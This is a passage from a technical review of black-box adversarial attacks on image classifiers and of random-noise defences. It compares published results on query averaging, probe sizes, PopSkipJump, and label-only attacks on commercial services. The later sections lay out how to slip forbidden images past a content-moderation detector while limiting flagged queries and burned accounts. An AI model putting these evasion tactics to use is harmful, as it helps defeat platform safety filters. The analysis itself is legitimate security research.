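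When Qin and colleagues let the budget grow with M, the number of answers averaged per query, up to 100,000 queries, NES still failed on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.1% of ImageNet images. However, NES used probes of only 0.001, and the noise was 20 times as large. Averaging ten answers reduces that ratio to about 6, so most of the attacker's comparisons are still close to guesses.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained a more dramatic result. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG19 on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries, first with input noise and then with feature noise.

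| Attack | No averaging | Tenfold averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.1 / 58.4 | 3.2 / 23.1 |
| SignHunter | 21.8 / 42.4 | 7.6 / 17.0 |
| NES | 58.0 / 77.9 | 78.8 / 86.0 |

The network's clean accuracy is the same in both columns, 94.92% with input noise and 94.93% with feature noise, so the noise was very probably the same too. Averaging removed almost all the protection that input noise gave against Square Attack. With feature noise, the network kept 23.1% accuracy, which is much better but well under half its accuracy under the standard attack. NES again did worse with averaging.

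### Why the two teams disagree about averaging

Both teams allowed 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, so neither limit explains why one team reports that averaging has limited effect while the other's VGG19 model has its accuracy under attack collapse.

One likely reason is that the VGG19 had gentler noise, which takes fewer repeats to cancel. The noise lowered the VGG19's clean accuracy by 1.4 points, whereas Qin and colleagues found that noise with ν = 0.02 lowered a WideResNet-28's by 3 points. The comparison is inexact because the networks are different.

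The choice of network also affects the results. In the averaging tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a ResNet50 with input noise kept 13.3% accuracy under Square Attack using tenfold averaging. This is close to the 12.1% of attacks that failed in the CIFAR-10 tests by Qin and colleagues.

The teams also count successes differently. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker observes a negative margin, which can happen by luck on a single noisy query. Averaging removes many of these lucky successes, so this team's figures may understate how much averaging helps attackers find images that the classifier usually gets wrong.

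The measurements therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest. Both sets of experiments show a large loss of protection against Square Attack with no change in the query budget.

An attacker with few queries has to choose the number of repeats more carefully. With 1,000 queries, SignHunter left the VGG19 with input noise at 22.7% when it queried each image once, 15.9% with five repeats and 23.3% with ten. On the ResNet50, Square Attack kept improving with more repeats, lowering the figure from 52.9% with single queries to 42.0% with five repeats and 35.0% with ten, even though ten repeats allowed it to test only about 100 images.

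### Taking larger steps

Raising the probe size μ makes each true change in the margin larger relative to the noise and requires no extra queries. For NES, this seems far more effective than averaging. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the probe size and the number of repeats, NES failed on only 5.0% of CIFAR-10 images against a WideResNet-28 with ν = 0.02. With the probe size fixed at 0.001, it failed on more than 40%, however many repeats it used within 10,000 queries. The two tests may have used different networks, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

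Probes can also be too large, because the margin curves over longer distances. Qin and colleagues report that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandits. They therefore fine-tune networks to tolerate a ν of 0.05, since an attacker can't match noise of that size with an equally large probe and expect the estimate to stay accurate.

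For Square Attack, the probe size is the share of the image that the first squares cover. Nguyen and colleagues varied this size on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries. The table gives the remaining accuracy at the smaller of their two noise levels, with input noise listed first and feature noise second.

| Size of first squares | VGG19 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 / 61.0 | 63.0 / 63.9 |
| 10% | 47.4 / 65.8 | 69.3 / 70.2 |
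| 20% | 32.1 / 59.7 | 56.1 / 58.0 |
| 30% | 27.0 / 54.9 | 47.1 / 51.9 |

Squares of 30% worked best in every column, and on ViT with input noise they lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with squares of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the odd rise at 10%, which contradicts their general statement that a stronger attack leads to lower robustness. Qin and colleagues also found a limit, as going from 30% to 50% doubled the average number of queries Square Attack needed.

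### A label-only attack built for random answers

Byun and colleagues measured large gains against HopSkipJump, and Nguyen and colleagues against SignFlip, but both attacks treat every label as reliable. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) redesigned HopSkipJump for classifiers whose answers are random. They conclude that randomised defences "offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks".

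The PopSkipJump paper first tested the original attack, HopSkipJump, on an MNIST digit classifier that returned a random wrong label on 5% of queries. The median distance HopSkipJump reached rose to 3.7 times its noiseless value, and to 6 times with 10% wrong labels. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority label helped, but at 10% the distance was still about twice the noiseless value. PopSkipJump reached the noiseless distance at both error rates, with fewer than half as many queries as the threefold vote.

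PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's bisection, which can't recover from a false answer, with a statistical model. Let t be the position on the line, from 0 at the misclassified image to 1 at the original. The attack assumes that the chance of getting the original label is

p(t) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) / (1 + exp(−4s(t − z))).

Here z is the position of the boundary, s is how sharply the labels change there, and ρ is the rate of errors that occur even far from the boundary. The attacker starts by treating all values on a grid as equally likely, queries the point whose label should give the most information about them, and updates the probabilities after every answer. A false label then shifts the estimate a little but does not permanently exclude the true boundary.

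The fitted values also tell the attacker how many probes to send. For B probes on an image with n values, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated normal and the true one is about

C = 1 / √(1 + (n − 1) / (Bα²)),

where α measures how strongly a probe's label depends on its movement across the boundary. If the labels change abruptly and the attacker is exactly on the boundary, α is (1 − 2ρ)√(2/π). On a noiseless CIFAR-10 classifier, the 100 probes of HopSkipJump's first round give a cosine of 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. That sounds hopeless, but the attack makes good progress with it. PopSkipJump works out how many noisy probes give the same cosine. With 10% random errors it is 156, and with 25% it is 400.

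The attacker also has to decide when to stop locating the boundary and start probing. PopSkipJump typically checks after every ten queries whether the better estimate of z would save at least ten probes, and starts probing when it wouldn't.

Longer probes reduce the number of queries PopSkipJump needs the most. It sets their length to the distance from the original times √n/100, which on CIFAR-10 makes them about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose this length because it hardly changed HopSkipJump's results on deterministic networks. On random classifiers, HopSkipJump with repeated queries performed much better when they gave it the longer probes, though PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. With its usual short probes, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump.

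### What "almost no extra robustness" means

Besides random label errors, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested four kinds of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- drawing the label at random according to the softmax probabilities, with a temperature that sets how random the draw is
- dropout, which switches off random neurons on each query
- Gaussian noise added to the input, as in RND
- cropping the image at random and resizing it

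On 500 images from each dataset, PopSkipJump reached almost the same median distance after 32 rounds at every noise level, and this distance matched the one HopSkipJump reached on the network without randomness. When labels were drawn at random from the softmax, PopSkipJump also did about as well as white-box attacks that had the exact gradient.

This measure of success differs from accuracy under attack at a fixed query budget, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and let the attack use as many queries as each round required. At high noise levels, an attack "may need a million queries".

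They also measured distance in a way that favours the attacker. The attack may end with an image just on the correctly classified side of the boundary, so they used the true probabilities to move it along the line from the original image until it reached the boundary. A real attacker would need further queries to find that point. They used this adjustment only to score the attack, and it makes the comparison between noise levels fairer.

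The PopSkipJump result is therefore compatible with the strong protection Byun and colleagues found. PopSkipJump shows that nearby adversarial examples still exist and that a label-only attacker with enough queries can reach them. In the fixed-budget tests, HopSkipJump with its usual settings does not reach them in 10,000 queries. Neither experiment measures how many images PopSkipJump would break in 10,000 queries, which is the number a provider would most like to know.

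### How many extra queries the noise still costs

Under the flat model, estimating the boundary's normal as accurately with noise as without it takes roughly 1 + (ν/μ)² times as many probes. PopSkipJump's probes change each colour value by about a hundredth of the current distance from the original image, so μ shrinks as the attack approaches it. The last column gives the same factor for HopSkipJump's probes on a CIFAR-10 image.

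| ℓ2 distance from the original | PopSkipJump's μ | Extra probes, ν = 0.01 | Extra probes, ν = 0.05 | HopSkipJump's probes, ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | × 1.02 | × 1.4 | × 45,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | × 2 | × 26 | × 2.9 million |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | × 5 | × 101 | × 12 million |
| 0.13 | 0.0013 | × 60 | × 1,480 | × 170 million |

Byun and colleagues found that noise with ν = 0.01 stopped most HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. According to the table, an attacker at that distance who used longer probes would need only about twice as many as without noise. Locating the boundary also becomes easier, because an error of about 0.01 is tolerable when the probes are that long. The noise probably worked in that experiment mostly because the attack's probes were tiny, so much of the protection should disappear when an attacker lengthens them.

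More of the protection remains if the attacker needs a smaller perturbation. Without noise, HopSkipJump needs 1,000 queries to reach a median distance of 0.56 and 20,000 to reach 0.13. Multiplying these counts by the factors for those distances gives about 4,000 and 1.2 million queries with ν = 0.01. At Clarifai's old price, the attacks would cost about $10 and $2,900 per image. These totals are rough because they apply the factor for the final distance to the whole attack and leave out the extra queries needed to find the boundary.

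With ν = 0.05, the same calculation gives about 80,000 queries for a distance of 0.56. A provider who has fine-tuned the network to tolerate that much noise could stop most such attacks by limiting each user to 10,000 queries. With ν = 0.01, the attacker would need fewer queries than that limit allows.

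## Label-only attacks on deployed services

How well random noise protects a service from a label-only attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Chen and colleagues doubt that such attacks are a practical threat. They argue that decision-based attacks need thousands of queries while score-based attacks need dozens, and that services have to return confidence scores.

Their figure for score-based attacks is reasonable. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Square Attack cut the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network from 77.11% to 52.27% in 100 queries. Their evidence on label-only attacks is weaker because it comes from RamBo alone. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (*RamBoAttack*, 2021) designed RamBo largely for hard cases, where earlier label-only attacks could not get within an ℓ2 distance of 0.9 even with 50,000 queries. In the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, HopSkipJump did far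 better than RamBo with fewer queries, though on a different network.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured several label-only attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. RayS reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 after 328 queries. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, or a typical change of about 7 levels per colour value on a 0–255 scale. The gap between score-based and label-only attacks is therefore often closer to dozens of queries against hundreds, although RayS was allowed twice the ℓ∞ distance used in the Square Attack test.

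*BlackboxBench* also finds that label-only attacks improved steadily between 2017 and 2022. The best in the benchmark is CISA, which combines queries with a substitute model, and the best random-search attack is RayS. But the benchmark allows 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks would not produce a single adversarial example with only 10,000. So when the attacker needs a particular wrong label, Chen and colleagues' "thousands" of queries is still a fair description or even an understatement.

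### What services return

Whether a service must return scores depends on who is using it. A company that pays for image recognition may want to know how confident the classifier is, while someone who uploads a photograph to a social media site only finds out whether the site accepts it. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would show its confidence scores to the people it is meant to stop.

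Recognition services differ in what they return. When Brendel and colleagues attacked Clarifai's models, the service returned scores only for the classes it identified. Vo and colleagues give logo and landmark detection on Google Cloud Vision as examples of services that expose only a label. The commercial detector of indecent images that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked returned a whole number from 1, "highly unlikely", to 5, "highly likely". With only five levels, most small changes to an image leave the level unchanged, so an attacker loses very little information by recording only whether the detector flags the image. These descriptions date from 2017 to 2023, and the services may return something different now.

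### Attacks on commercial classifiers

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped each picture to 100 × 100 pixels and gave the attack only the top name. An attack succeeded if Clarifai then returned a different name or none.

"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks: Reliable Attacks Against Black-Box Machine Learning Models" shows five successful examples for each of two Clarifai models but omits the number of queries used. A few perturbations were as small as those on ordinary ImageNet networks. Most had a mean squared size between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 levels per colour value on a 0–255 scale, and left slightly visible noise in some pictures. The examples show that a label-only attack could work on a commercial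 model in 2017, but ten chosen pictures cannot give a success rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the commercial detector on 200 pictures. To avoid collecting new indecent images, they used pictures from ImageNet that another classifier had confidently labelled as indecent. They counted a query as flagged if the detector gave it a 4 or a 5. RayS reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255 after 225 queries. Changes of that size were noticeable, but the content of the pictures was still clear. At Clarifai's old price, 225 queries would cost about 54 cents per picture.

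The detector was harder to fool than the ResNet-50, where RayS got to 8/255 with a similar number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to the image format. A real service accepts ordinary image files, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't change a value by less than 1. The researchers therefore had to set RayS's precision to 1/255, about four times coarser than usual.

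Rounding affects HopSkipJump far more. At an ℓ2 distance of 8 on a CIFAR-10 image, its usual probe changes a typical colour value by about an eightieth of a level, and saving the image as a file would erase nearly all of that change. An attacker on a real service therefore has to lengthen the probes anyway, which makes them less sensitive to noise. The experiments by Byun and colleagues probably overstate how much protection the same noise would add to a service that accepts only image files.

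The explanation based on rounding is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The detector may use a more robust network, filter its inputs or add noise. An outsider could send the same picture many times, and a change in the answer would show that something in the service is random. A constant answer would prove little, because a little noise rarely changes the label of a picture far from the boundary, and the service might store its earlier answers. The same uncertainty applies to the Clarifai models, which Brendel and colleagues found harder to attack than VGG-19. The results from these two services therefore can't show how well a particular defence works.

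### The cost of being flagged

Both tests used services whose customers are expected to send all sorts of pictures. A social media site may instead restrict or close the account of someone who keeps uploading forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier assigns to a forbidden class, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

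One estimate, based on two platforms' published rules in 2023, is that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations". The estimate is an informed guess, because the platforms do not publish how their filters work.

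The table gives their query counts for the ResNet-50, with the original class of each image treated as forbidden. The ℓ2 attacks had to reach a median distance of 10 and the ℓ∞ attacks 8/255. The last two columns are calculated at Clarifai's old price, without its free allowance, for an attacker who abandons each account after seven flagged queries.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Price | Accounts |
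|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (ℓ2) | 9,731 | 4,975 | $23.35 | 711 |
| Boundary Attack (ℓ2) | 4,555 | 3,843 | $10.93 | 549 |
| Sign-OPT (ℓ2) | 2,873 | 1,528 | $6.90 | 219 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 1,752 | 953 | $4.20 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ∞) | 3,591 | 1,789 | $8.62 | 256 |
| RayS (ℓ∞) | 328 | 244 | $0.79 | 35 |

An attack that costs less than a dollar in queries may therefore use up dozens of accounts. Score-based attacks have the same problem, because they start from the forbidden image and the service flags nearly every query before the last.

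### Attacks that avoid flags

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker measures the distance to the boundary. If the attacker divides the line between a misclassified image and the original into 10,000 steps, bisection finds the boundary in about 14 queries, around half of which are flagged. The attacker can instead start at the misclassified end and move one step at a time towards the original. This may take thousands of queries, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, then search the last 100 steps one at a time, which takes at most about 200 queries and two flags.

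This works well for RayS. On the commercial detector, it cut the number of flagged queries from 172 to 79 while raising the total from 225 to 311. Under the seven-violation rule, the attacker would need 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. On the ResNet-50, a version with the two-stage search needed fewer flagged queries and slightly fewer unflagged ones than the original RayS. It saved queries by ending a search as soon as the new distance was clearly shorter than the old one.

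The ℓ2 attacks gained much less. The best version of HopSkipJump needed about 610 flagged queries instead of 953, but its unflagged queries rose from about 800 to more than 1.1 million. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, this version is nearly twice as expensive as the original. At 10,000 times, it is about a quarter cheaper. Even then, a single account limited to 2,400 posts a day would need more than 15 months to send the queries.

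*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that Debenedetti and colleagues "overlooked" the cost of unflagged queries, so that their attacks send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. "Overlooked" is too harsh, since their formula includes that cost and they call their ℓ2 attacks likely impractical, but they often set the cost to zero when comparing attacks. On the ResNet-50 figures, HopSkipJump sends closer to 200,000 unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is still far too many for most attackers. *Rewriting the Budget* proposes attacks that keep the total cost low instead of avoiding flags no matter how many unflagged queries that takes.

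*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) makes the opposite objection, that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This seems right for a single account on a closely watched service, but it is less clear when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts that the provider cannot link.

### What noise would add

Noise makes attackers send more queries, and many of the extra ones would be flagged. The earlier estimates for HopSkipJump with longer probes, which are for a CIFAR-10 network and a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56, give a rough idea of the effect. The table assumes that half of the queries are flagged.

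| Noise size ν | Queries | Price | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $2.40 | 500 | about 70 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | $10 | 2,000 | about 290 |
| 0.05 | 80,000 | $190 | 40,000 | about 5,700 |

Noise with ν = 0.01 adds less than $8 to the price of an attack but requires more than 200 extra accounts. Modest noise might therefore be worth having on a service that punishes flagged uploads, though it would hardly deter an attacker who only pays per query. These are extrapolations, because Debenedetti and colleagues added no noise to the classifiers they attacked, and the noise experiments by Byun, Qin and Nguyen and their colleagues report success within a total query budget, not the number of flagged queries.

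Noise would probably affect RayS less. Suppose the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and RayS crosses it after changing every colour value by 8 levels. If the boundary is flat, each level brings the image about 0.06 closer to it, six times as far as noise with ν = 0.01 typically moves it. A search in whole levels would then seldom get a false answer. Noise disrupts the finer searches in the ℓ2 attacks more easily. In half of the searches with steps of 0.001 straight towards the boundary, the same noise would trigger a false flag before the attacker got within about 0.01 of it. The attacker would have to repeat the search to get a more precise distance, and each repeat would add another flag.

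Penalties also reduce one drawback of noise. In the earlier example, an attacker who resubmitted the same forbidden picture 100 times had a 90% chance of getting it through. If the provider blocks the account after seven flagged uploads, the chance falls to 15% per account. But a provider that combines noise with penalties has to allow for more false accusations against honest users.

Providers can also look for series of similar queries, and Vo and colleagues give this as one reason to keep attacks short. Researchers have built several detectors of this kind, including Blacklight. Debenedetti and colleagues left these detectors out of their analysis. Their step-by-step searches would be easy to detect because they send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. The averaging attack is even easier to detect because it sends the same picture several times. An attacker could disguise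 the repeats by changing each copy slightly, but those changes would add to the noise that the repeats are meant to cancel.
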